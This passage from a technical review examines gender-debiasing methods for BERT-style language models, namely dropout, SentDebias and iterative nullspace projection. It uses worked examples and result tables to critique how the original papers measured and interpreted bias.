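Dividing the remaining values by 1 − p keeps the average unchanged. With p = 0.2, a value of 4 becomes 0 in a fifth of cases and 4/0.8 = 5 in the rest, which averages 4. According to the *Dropout* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, dropout zeroes a new random selection of values on each training pass and changes none after training. Any effect on bias when the model is used must therefore come from how its weights adapted to the omissions.

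Devlin and colleagues released BERT with two dropout rates, both 0.10. One applies to attention weights. When BERT updates a token's vector, it gives every token in the text a relevance score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The update is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose "nurse" has a weight of 0.5 in the update for the gap in "The nurse said ___ was tired". At a dropout rate of 0.15, this weight becomes 0 in 15% of training passes, and the gap then receives nothing directly from "nurse". In the other passes, the weight becomes 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59.

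Dropout rarely disconnects two words completely. BERT-base runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each of its 12 layers, so 144 weights connect the gap to "nurse". A dropout rate of 0.10 removes about 14 of them on average, and a rate of 0.15 removes about 22. Information about "nurse" can also reach the gap through other words.

The second rate applies to hidden activations, the numbers in the tokens' vectors as they pass through the network. In BERT Large, raising this rate from 0.10 to 0.20 means that dropout zeroes an average of about 205 numbers per vector, up from about 102, at each point where it acts.

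### The attention hypothesis

Webster and colleagues proposed dropout as a debiasing method. They reasoned that attention reinforces associations between the words in a sentence, so interrupting it might weaken gendered associations. In the example, a model that can't always rely on "nurse" must sometimes predict the pronoun from words such as "said" and "tired", which reveal little about gender. This might weaken the link between "nurse" and "she".

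Webster and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis and tested only whether bias scores fell. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) later described it as something they had shown. The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) more accurately calls it a proposal. There appears to be no direct test, such as raising the attention dropout rate alone and checking whether the model's links between professions and pronouns weaken. Webster and colleagues used higher rates than usual for both kinds of dropout in the BERT setting they reported, so the result can't show which one mattered.

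The closest evidence comes from changing attention in a different way. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) took models they had fine-tuned to detect sexist or toxic text and multiplied every relevance score s_j by a constant β. A β below 1 spreads attention over more words, and a β above 1 concentrates it on fewer. They measured fairness by how much predictions changed when they swapped gender words in a sentence. For each model and dataset, they chose the β that most improved fairness with a small loss in performance. BERT did best with broader attention on all three datasets (β between 0.3 and 0.5). RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, did best with narrower attention on two of the three (β of 4 and 9).

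Zayed and colleagues explain that broader attention helps if the model has been focusing on stereotypical words, but it can also expose the model to stereotypical words it had been ignoring. The experiment doesn't test dropout, which removes connections at random instead of broadening attention, but it does suggest that disturbing attention has no single, predictable effect on bias.

Theory gives another reason for doubt. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved that dropout shrinks an effect that depends on k inputs together by a factor of

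(1 − p)^k

At p = 0.2, an effect that needs only one input keeps 80% of its strength, while one that needs three keeps 0.8³ = 51%. Predicting "she" from "nurse" takes only one word, while working out who a pronoun refers to takes several words together, so on this account dropout should weaken pronoun resolution more than the stereotype. The result may not carry over directly to BERT, because the inputs inside a network are hidden units, not words, and Lengerich and colleagues did not study language models or social bias.

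Dropout might also spread an association across the network without weakening it. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT models with and without dropout and then tried to edit individual facts in them. One of their two editing techniques worked less well on the models trained with dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models store several independent copies of a fact, so that no single omission can remove it. If stereotypes are stored the same way, more dropout could make them harder to remove.

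### Results for BERT and ALBERT

Webster and colleagues trained the released BERT Large for another 100,000 steps on a random sample of English Wikipedia. This took three and a half hours, compared with 36 hours for their CDA model, which they trained from scratch. They tried dropout rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and reported results for 0.15 on attention weights and 0.20 on hidden activations.

They repeated the experiment with ALBERT Large, whose released version uses no dropout. They tried dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and reported results with both rates set to 0.05. The bias measures and ± figures are defined as in their CDA results, and 0 again means no detected link to gender.

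| Measure | BERT, released | BERT, more dropout | ALBERT, released | ALBERT, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (r) | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| STS-B (r) | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| Bias in Bios (slope) | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DisCo, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
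| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| STS-B accuracy | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.00 |
| Bias in Bios accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Dropout's most striking effect on BERT was to lower the DisCo score for first names from 3.4 to 0.7. CDA, whose word list contained no names, barely changed that score.

However, a model that produced the same bland completions regardless of the person in the sentence would also have a DisCo score of 0. The fall in BERT's score may therefore mean that it became less sensitive to names in general.

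The accuracy figures also suggest some general damage. Coreference accuracy fell by five points. On STS-B, the standard deviation of 0.15 suggests that training sometimes failed. For example, four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.54 would produce roughly the reported figures. A system that learned a task badly may show a weaker gender pattern for that reason alone, so the fall in the STS-B correlation is hard to interpret.

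*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared BERT models that differed only in the random seeds used to train them. The gender correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 on sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 on pronoun resolution. The STS-B change from 0.56 to 0.43 is well within the sentence similarity range, so it could be due to chance. The coreference result of 0.10 is below the pronoun resolution range, so it is stronger evidence that dropout had an effect.

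In ALBERT, the coreference and STS-B correlations fell with almost no loss of accuracy, but both DisCo scores rose. DisCo measures the pretrained model directly, so its scores should also have fallen if dropout worked simply by weakening that model's gender associations. Webster and colleagues still concluded that developers should keep dropout in their models.

Webster and colleagues included BERT's default dropout rate of 0.10 in their search but did not report the results of training for 100,000 more steps at that rate, so some of the fall from 3.4 to 0.7 could come from the extra training. Their experiment with first names is a rough substitute for this comparison. In it, 100,000 extra steps with same-gender swaps left the DisCo score for the unswapped names almost unchanged, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

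### Choosing the setting by the bias scores

Webster and colleagues say their table shows the "best results (lowest correlation metrics)" from the search. They chose the dropout rates by the same measures they used to judge the method. This makes dropout look better than it is, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by luck.

A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. Three values for each of two dropout rates make nine combinations. The coreference correlation is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, so its standard error is 0.08/√5 = 0.036. If all nine combinations were equally good, the lowest of the nine averages would still fall about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.05, below the true value. The figure for STS-B is almost the same. Such luck could explain over a third of the STS-B improvement of 0.13, but only about a fifth of the coreference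 improvement of 0.27. Differences between pretraining runs, which the calculation leaves out, would make the effect larger.

The usual remedy is to choose the dropout setting with one group of tests and report results on another. Later studies used tests that weren't involved in choosing the original setting, and their results are mixed. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of English and Maltese models, dropout lowered the CrowS-Pairs and SEAT scores of English BERT and a multilingual BERT. In BERTu, a Maltese model, the CrowS-Pairs score fell slightly but the SEAT score rose.

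*FairPy* (2023), which introduces a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, also reports conflicting results. After retraining with dropout, BERT and GPT-2 both had smaller association effect sizes but higher StereoSet stereotype scores. The retraining text was Yelp reviews plus counterfactual copies, so the experiment combines dropout with CDA. *FairPy* concludes from the smaller effect sizes that the method removes much of the gender information, but the higher stereotype scores make this doubtful.

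### No word list, and no control

The main attraction of dropout is that it doesn't require choosing which words or groups to protect. Webster's (2020) blog post, *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, presents it as a general-purpose method that might reduce correlations nobody has specified, but Webster and colleagues tested it only on gender.

The lack of a target is also dropout's main weakness. It cannot discard the link between "nurse" and "she" while deliberately keeping the link between "surgeon" and "scalpel". Webster and colleagues froze most of BERT's layers before training it on STS-B, so the model had to rely on what those layers had learned in pretraining. The dropout model lost accuracy, and they concluded that dropout had removed some useful features. The CDA model stayed as accurate as the released one.

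Other studies have found that dropout can hurt performance. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) applied dropout to five models, including BERT and GPT-2. On average, it lowered the StereoSet language modelling score by 2.1 points and the score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, by 3.1. Kaneko and colleagues applied more dropout while fine-tuning BERT on nine GLUE tasks. Performance rose on five tasks and fell on four. On every task, the change was less favourable for sentences with female words or occupations than for the full test set, though the gap was always under 0.6 points.

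Dropout also does not control which group benefits. Unlike CDA, it leaves the text unbalanced. If a model can rely less on the profession to predict a pronoun, its predictions move towards the pronouns' overall frequencies, which may be far from equal.

Suppose that "he" makes up 75% of the he/she pronouns in the training text, 80% of those that refer to doctors and 10% of those that refer to nurses. Weakening the link between pronoun and profession would move the model's predicted share of "he" towards 75% for both. The prediction for nurses would become more balanced until it reached 50%, then less balanced. For doctors, it would fall by at most five percentage points, so the model would still favour "he".

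The recommendation to keep dropout also conflicts with how developers now train large models. Liu and colleagues note that developers have largely stopped using dropout because these models are usually trained on each text only once, which leaves little overfitting to prevent. In their experiments with BERT-base and two GPT-style models, the versions trained without dropout were better at predicting text, grammar, question answering and logical inference. Liu and colleagues did not measure social bias, so their results do not show whether removing dropout also made the models more stereotyped.

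## SentDebias: subtracting a bias subspace found by principal components

Unlike dropout, SentDebias has the user choose a specific bias, such as gender or religion, to remove from a model's sentence vectors. Liang and colleagues designed SentDebias as an extension of Hard-Debias.

### From word lists to a subspace

The method has four steps:

1. List sets of words that differ only in the attribute, such as man/woman or synagogue/church/mosque.
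2. Find natural sentences that contain a listed word, and make a copy of each for every other group.
3. Compute a vector for every sentence, and use principal component analysis to find the few directions that best capture the differences between the copies.
4. Remove those directions from the vector of any new sentence.

Liang and colleagues used ten word pairs for gender, including he/she, father/mother and John/Mary, and six word triples for religion. The second step makes the same swaps as CDA, but it uses the swapped sentences only to estimate a subspace, not to train the model. Some of the sentence pairs are imperfect. For example, the gender list has his/her but not "him", so "He said they had paid him" becomes "She said they had paid him", which seems to be about two people.

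The sentences come from Wikipedia articles, written film reviews, Reddit discussions, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and spoken video reviews. The *Friends* sentences average 8 words, compared with 24 for Wikipedia. One line of dialogue, "that's the kind of strength that I want in the man I love", is paired with a copy ending in "the woman I love". Liang and colleagues wanted this variety because they assumed that a single gender subspace exists across all sentences, and a narrow sample might miss it.

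The sentence representation was BERT's "pooled output" rather than an average of its hidden states. The pooled output is the final hidden state of a marker at the start of the text, passed through one more layer.

Principal component analysis first centres the sentence vectors x_i by subtracting a mean from each. The first component is then the direction of greatest spread, the v of length 1 that maximises

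Σ (x_i · v)²

The second component does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first k components, v_1 to v_k, span the bias subspace. The debiased version of a sentence vector h is

h − Σ (h · v_j) v_j

where the sum runs over the k components. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes SentDebias, notes that k is usually 1, in which case the subspace is a single bias direction.

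SentDebias skips the equalizing step of Hard-Debias because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that would need it. Liang and colleagues argue that skipping it does no harm, because the debiased vector is still perpendicular to the bias subspace "and therefore contains no bias". That conclusion holds only if bias is defined as whatever lies in the estimated subspace.

### Which mean to subtract

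Principal component analysis ignores which sentences are male and which are female. It finds the directions in which the sentence vectors vary most, and a sentence's topic usually affects its vector more than the gender of one word does. The centring therefore has to cancel out the topic. Equation 3, as printed in Liang and colleagues' paper, has the opposite effect.

Equation 3 subtracts the male mean from each male sentence's vector and the female mean from each female sentence's vector. In an example with two pairs of sentences, the first number in each vector represents gender and the second represents topic. The male mean is (1, 0) and the female mean is (−1, 0), while the means of the two pairs are (0, 3) and (0, −3).

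| Sentence | Vector | After subtracting the group mean | After subtracting the pair mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, about sport | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Female, about sport | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Male, about cooking | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Female, about cooking | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−1, 0) |

Subtracting group means leaves only the variation in topic, so the first component is (0, 1). Removing it turns both male vectors into (1, 0) and both female vectors into (−1, 0), which no longer encode the topic but still encode gender perfectly. Subtracting pair means instead makes the first component (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 3) for both sport sentences and (0, −3) for both cooking sentences, so gender is gone and the topic remains, as intended.

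Subtracting one overall mean would not work either, because that mean is (0, 0) here and the vectors would not change. The squared values add up to 36 for topic and 4 for gender, so the first component would again be the topic direction.

The same thing happens with real vectors. Write the two vectors of pair i as t_i + g_i and t_i − g_i, where t_i is their midpoint and g_i is half the difference between them. Let t and g without a subscript be the averages over all pairs. Subtracting the group means leaves

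(t_i − t) + (g_i − g) and (t_i − t) − (g_i − g)

The average gender difference g, which the method is supposed to find, has cancelled out. The variation in topic remains, plus any variation in how strongly gender shows up from one sentence to the next. Subtracting the pair's own mean instead leaves only g_i and −g_i.

Hard-Debias subtracts each pair's mean from its word vectors, which *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) explains is equivalent to working with the differences between paired words. The tool for adjusting word vectors in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) also subtracts each pair's midpoint. But *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), which applies SentDebias to text classification, reprints the formula with the mean indexed by group rather than by pair.

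Equation 3 may be a slip. Liang and colleagues present their method as an extension of Hard-Debias, and they would have little reason to build matched pairs if the calculation ignored the matching. Their pseudocode also replaces equation 3's index on the mean with the letter they otherwise use to number the matched sets. However, the only mean they define is the group mean.

Which version the released program uses is unclear. The instructions that Liang and colleagues published with their code do not specify the centring, and neither do those for McGill-NLP's *bias-bench* (2022), the code for Meade and colleagues' survey, which reuses parts of the original program. Finding out requires reading the source files. Lower bias scores would not identify the version, because removing any strong direction, including a topic direction, changes the cosines that SEAT depends on.

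### Results on the association tests

Liang and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base with six SEAT gender tests. Three represent gender with first names and three with words such as "he" and "woman".

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Career/family, names | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| Career/family, gender words | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| Mathematics/arts, names | 0.254 | 0.194 |
| Mathematics/arts, gender words | 0.253 | 0.194 |
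| Science/arts, names | 0.636 | 0.540 |
| Science/arts, gender words | 0.399 | −0.075 |
| Average absolute effect size | 0.354 | 0.256 |

The average fell by 28%, and five of the six scores moved closer to 0. The other score changed from a slight stereotypical association to one four times as large in the opposite direction. An effect size doesn't depend on the scale of the associations, so even a small difference left after the projection can produce a large score of either sign.

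The starting value of 0.354 also depends on the test setup. Meade and colleagues measured 0.620 for the same version of BERT before debiasing.

Liang and colleagues compared SentDebias with simpler methods. Applying Hard-Debias to BERT's word vectors and averaging them gave an average effect size of 0.861, far worse than leaving BERT unchanged. They take this as evidence that debiasing the words is not enough to debias a sentence. Estimating the subspace from bland templates such as "This is ___." gave 0.298, so the templates account for more than half of the total improvement and the natural sentences for the rest. SEAT's sentences are also bland templates, which may have helped the simpler version.

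The gains were less consistent for other models. Liang and colleagues also debiased ELMo, another sentence model from 2018, and three copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned on different tasks: SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and QNLI (judging whether a passage answers a question). The results below are averages of each model's individual test scores.

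| Model | Average before | Average after | Tests that moved closer to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 0.354 | 0.256 | 5 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 0.181 | 0.218 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI | 0.365 | 0.322 | 4 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 4 of 6 |

Of the 30 scores, 18 improved, but the average for the CoLA model got worse. Most of the improvement in the SST-2 model came from one test, mathematics against arts with names, which went from 1.153 to −0.755. In the QNLI model, the science test with gender words went from −0.087 to 0.716.

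Some of these changes may not be caused by the projection. Under the released code's instructions, the user fine-tunes BERT once with debiasing on and once with it off, then compares the two models. Two fine-tuning runs can differ by chance, and the published scores include no measure of that variation.

### The religion measure

SEAT compares two groups at a time, so for three religions Liang and colleagues used a different score, the mean average cosine (MAC), which runs from 0 to 2, with 1 as the ideal. SentDebias brought the score closer to 1 in pretrained BERT (0.035 to 0.379), the SST-2 model (1.200 to 1.000) and the CoLA model (0.243 to 0.757).

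MAC probably does not measure bias between religions. It averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between concept words and the words for all the religions together. Suppose a negative concept has a cosine of 0.2 with Muslim words, −0.2 with Christian words and 0 with Jewish words. The distances are 0.8, 1.2 and 1, so the score is a perfect 1 even though the concept is closer to Muslim words than to Christian ones. A model that gave every sentence almost the same vector would treat the religions alike but score close to 0. BERT's initial score of 0.035 means that the average cosine was about 0.97, so its vectors nearly all pointed the same way. The rise to 0.379 means that the vectors spread out, which does not show that BERT treats the religions more equally.

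Liang and colleagues misread the scale when they cite the change from 0.035 in pretrained BERT to 1.200 after fine-tuning on SST-2 as an example of fine-tuning increasing bias. The score of 1.200 is much closer to the ideal.

A single bias direction, the usual choice, can capture the difference between two group averages. Three averages usually form a triangle, which spans two dimensions, so one direction can't capture all the differences between Jewish, Christian and Muslim sentences. Removing it leaves a second direction along which the groups can still differ.

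### More sentences, and more varied ones

Two experiments tested whether the choice of sentences matters. In the first, Liang and colleagues split 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts, estimated the subspace from every possible combination of parts, and measured the average effect size after debiasing. Using more sentences reduced the effect size in both models, though the decline soon levelled off in the QNLI model but not in the SST-2 model. It also made the results vary less from one combination to another.

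The second experiment kept the number of sentences at 1,080 and varied the number of sources from one to four. Effect sizes fell as the number of sources rose, and in the QNLI model they also became more stable. The CoLA model showed similar trends in both experiments.

The lower average effect sizes support the use of large and varied samples. The greater stability is weaker evidence because the design produces part of it. Any two combinations of four parts out of five share three parts, so they are bound to give similar results, and there is only one way to use all five. The same applies to the four sources.

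These experiments also provide only indirect support for the assumption that all sentences share one gender subspace. A direct test would estimate one subspace from *Friends* and another from Wikipedia, for example, and check whether their directions are similar.

### The cost in accuracy

To find out whether the projection removes useful information, Liang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the debiased vectors for each task.

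| Model and task | Original vectors | Debiased vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | −3.6 |
| BERT, CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | −2.2 |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
| ELMo, SST-2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | +0.4 |
| ELMo, CoLA | 39.1 | 37.1 | −2.0 |

Debiasing raised BERT's error rate on SST-2 from 7.3% to 10.9%, an increase of about half, so "Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" is too generous in concluding that debiasing does not hurt performance. The increase is large for a method that removes at most a few of 768 dimensions, but ELMo improved slightly on the same task, which suggests that chance may play a part.

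Liang and colleagues offer a different explanation for each task. Sentiment datasets contain gender bias of their own, so a classifier that can no longer use gender may lose some accuracy it had gained from that bias. On CoLA, the projection may leave a sentence vector that no longer matches the sentence's pronouns, which would make grammar harder to judge. Neither explanation has been tested directly. One way to check would be to remove a random direction and see whether accuracy falls as much.

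### Limits of a single fixed projection

SentDebias removes the gender component from every sentence, even when gender is part of the meaning, as in Liang and colleagues' example "she gave birth to me". Hard-Debias, which works on words, exempts a list of those that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", but no comparable list exists for sentences. *Bias Score*, which proposes a way to estimate gender bias in individual sentences, describes being unable to recognise neutral sentences as a general problem for sentence debiasing. Liang and colleagues accept that removing gender from every sentence could harm performance on data with many gendered sentences.

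The subspace is also specific to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the vectors, so a direction that encoded gender before may not encode it afterwards. Liang and colleagues had to estimate the subspace again for each fine-tuned model. A developer therefore cannot debias BERT once and distribute the result for others to fine-tune, which reduces the advantage of not having to retrain.

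*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* compared linear debiasing of word vectors with versions that can also remove nonlinear patterns, and found no significant difference on WEAT. Using only a linear projection may therefore miss little, at least for word vectors and as measured by WEAT.

The number of directions seems to matter more. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) removed principal components from three sets of word vectors. Removing the first component eliminated most of the "direct bias", meaning how far words lie along the gender direction. The associations that WEAT measures did not disappear, because they were spread over several dimensions. Removing more components would remove more of these associations, but each additional component is more likely to carry other information too.

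## INLP: projecting out what a series of classifiers can find

SentDebias estimates its bias subspace once and does not check whether gender is still detectable afterwards, whereas iterative nullspace projection (INLP) includes that check. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced INLP in *Null It Out* as a way to remove any labelled attribute from a set of vectors.

### The algorithm

The input is a set of vectors, each with a label such as "male" or "female". The procedure has four steps:

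1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with the classifier's weights is 0.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

With two groups, the weights form a single vector w, and the projection is the matrix

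P = I − w wᵀ / (w · w)

Multiplying x by P subtracts the component of x along w, as in Hard-Debias and SentDebias. INLP differs only in how it finds the direction. Its goal is linear guardedness, which Ravfogel and colleagues define as the condition that no linear classifier can predict the attribute more accurately than always guessing the majority class.

Suppose three numbers represent each of four biographies, and the third number records the topic. The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

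| Biography | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, sport | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Man, cooking | (1, 4, −3) | (0, 4, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |
| Woman, sport | (−1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Woman, cooking | (−1, −4, −3) | (0, −4, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |

At the start, the closest man and woman are the two in sport, who differ only in the first number. The classifier with the widest margin therefore uses w = (1, 0, 0), and the projection sets the first number to 0. The two cooking biographies still differ in the second number, so the next classifier uses w = (0, 1, 0) and gets three of the four right. After the second projection, each man has the same vector as one of the women, so no classifier can tell them apart, but the vectors still encode the topic.

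The check for chance accuracy needs to use vectors that were not used to fit the projection. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, showed that vectors used to fit it tend to end up near vectors with the opposite label, which pushes measured accuracy below chance.

### What the proofs cover, and what a round costs

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for two groups, successive classifiers are orthogonal (w₁ · w₂ = 0) if they are trained by stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss, starting from weights of zero. Training changes a linear classifier's weights by adding multiples of the training vectors. After the first projection, all of those vectors are perpendicular to w₁, so w₂, which is a sum of their multiples, is perpendicular to w₁ too.

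The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and their product is itself a projection. It maps every vector into the intersection of the nullspaces, where the vector's dot product with each classifier's weights is 0, so a later round can't restore what an earlier one removed. The paper's code computes this intersection directly from all the classifiers, so the result holds even when the assumptions fail.

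They also limit the damage from a single round. If w has length 1, and d and d_P are the distances between vectors x and x′ before and after the projection, then

|d − d_P| ≤ |w · x − w · x′|

The projection doesn't change the distance between two vectors with the same component along w. But w is whatever direction the classifier learned, and if it mixes gender with something useful, the projection removes some of the useful information too.

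Each round removes one dimension when there are two groups, and up to k dimensions when there are k groups. The example went from three dimensions to one. BERT-base has 768, so a few rounds remove only a small share of them, but some experiments run for hundreds of rounds.

### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, widely used word embeddings with 300 numbers per word. From the 150,000 most common words, they selected the 7,500 furthest towards "he" on the he–she axis, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. They ran 35 rounds of INLP with a classifier that sorted words into these three groups, which can remove up to 105 dimensions in total.

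Before INLP, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After INLP, accuracy fell to 49.3%, which is chance level. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A linear classifier can only add up weighted numbers from a vector, whereas the network can also use combinations of them, such as whether two numbers have the same sign. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore warn that the method protects the attribute only when the vectors are used with a linear classifier.

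Other measures also gave conflicting results. Three WEAT tests no longer found a significant association, and the words no longer formed separate male and female clusters. However, professions kept many of their old neighbours. For each profession, the researchers counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned male, then correlated this count with the profession's original position on the gender axis. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless. For example, "chemist" could be close to other scientific words, which once leaned male, simply because they are all about science.

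### Learned directions and principal components

INLP may do better than earlier projection methods only because it removes more directions. To check, Ravfogel and colleagues compared removing ten directions learned by INLP, which reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, with removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences between pairs such as she/he and mother/father, which left it at 80.7%. The test favours INLP, because each round trains on the same kind of labels that the final classifier predicts. Still, the gap suggests that word pairs chosen by people miss much of the gender information.

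SentDebias also starts from chosen word pairs, but it keeps their principal components, which may not be the directions that best identify gender. For example, the male vector might be 5 higher than the female one along one direction in half of the pairs and 5 lower in the rest, but 1 higher along a second direction in every pair. Principal component analysis ranks the first direction higher because its average squared difference is 25 rather than 1. A classifier could learn more about gender from the second direction, where the difference is smaller but consistent.

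Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, compared the two approaches on GloVe. Removing the first principal component of the word-pair differences lowered the WEAT effect size for mathematics against arts only from 1.57 to 1.56, while removing the first INLP direction lowered it to 1.10. Removing up to ten principal components did not significantly change how well a linear classifier predicted gender. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 80.7%, because ten components should capture nearly the same directions as the ten differences they come from.

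### Training within one profession at a time

To use INLP in a document classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues first train the network on its task. They then apply INLP to the vectors that enter the final linear layer and retrain only that layer. If the vectors are guarded, the layer can't use the attribute.

However, a dataset can be guarded as a whole without being guarded within each profession. Suppose that, along some direction, female nurses score 1 and male nurses −1, while female surgeons score −1 and male surgeons 1. If the four groups are equally large, the score doesn't predict gender across the whole dataset, but it predicts gender perfectly among nurses. Such differences can affect the TPR gap, which compares men and women within a profession.

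The INLP paper's solution is to train each round's gender classifier only on members of one randomly chosen profession. The resulting projection still applies to everyone. The paper uses this version in both of its classification experiments. Hiding an attribute doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates, so it measures the gaps in those rates directly.

### Tweets with a controlled skew

In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly race was correlated with the task label, sentiment. They used tweets labelled as African American English or Standard American English, with emojis indicating whether each was happy or sad. They kept the overall numbers balanced and changed only the proportion of each dialect within each sentiment. At a ratio of 0.8, African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The vectors came from a network built on DeepMoji,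 an encoder trained to predict emojis.

| Ratio | TPR gap before | TPR gap after INLP | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

INLP narrowed the gap at every ratio, but at the two highest ratios accuracy fell by 15 and 17 points. Some loss is expected, because dialect alone predicts sentiment 80% of the time at a ratio of 0.8. But if INLP had removed only the dialect information, accuracy should have returned to about 0.76, its level without the skew. The fall to 0.67 suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment. That loss would make the smaller gap less impressive, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

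The loss of accuracy was partly due to the number of rounds, which Ravfogel and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. At a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, and the larger losses came later.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe another cause. They prove that a maximum-margin classifier can put weight on task features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary, even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. INLP then deletes part of the task information along with the attribute. Training within one sentiment class should weaken this effect, so the effect may not explain the whole loss in the tweet experiment.

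Kumar and colleagues also applied INLP to task classifiers that did not use the attribute, so an ideal method would have changed nothing. When the attribute and the task label were correlated, accuracy eventually fell to chance on a logical inference task and below 60% on two tweet tasks. Their setup was harsher than the original INLP setup because they did not retrain the final layer. Stopping early did not avoid the problem in a synthetic task, where the classifier relied on the attribute more after several rounds than it had before.

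### Biographies

The experiment closest to a real application used 393,423 biographies and 28 professions from the *Bias in Bios* data. Ravfogel and colleagues summarised the TPR gaps by their root mean square:

√(mean of gap² over professions)

For gaps of −0.15 and 0.10, the root mean square is √((0.0225 + 0.01)/2) = 0.127. The experiments tested three ways of turning a biography into a vector. One used BERT, without fine-tuning, and took the final hidden state of the marker at the start of the text.

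| Representation | INLP rounds | Profession accuracy (%) | TPR gap | Correlation of gaps with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Summed word vectors | 150 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, the gap fell by almost half. The correlation fell too, so the remaining gaps follow the gender make-up of the professions less closely. An earlier study that deleted names and pronouns from the biographies still found a correlation of 0.71 when it used word vectors.

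Accuracy fell by 5.7 points, or about 5,600 more mistakes on the 98,344 test biographies. The 300 rounds removed up to 39% of BERT's dimensions. The experiment did not compare this with removing 300 random directions, so we can't tell how much of either change came from removing gender.

### One projection along the difference of means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that most of these rounds are unnecessary. An SVM chooses its direction from the points near the boundary and ignores the rest of each group. Their alternative, Mean Projection, uses every point and removes the direction

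w = mean of group 1 − mean of group 2

In the four-biography example, the men's mean is (1, 2, 0) and the women's is (−1, −2, 0). Removing the direction between them moves both means to (0, 0, 0) in one step and keeps two dimensions instead of one. However, gender is still detectable within each topic, because the first number is now 0.8 for the man in sport and −0.8 for the woman in sport, with the signs reversed in cooking.

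Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments with both methods. SimLex-999 measures how well similarities between word vectors match human judgements.

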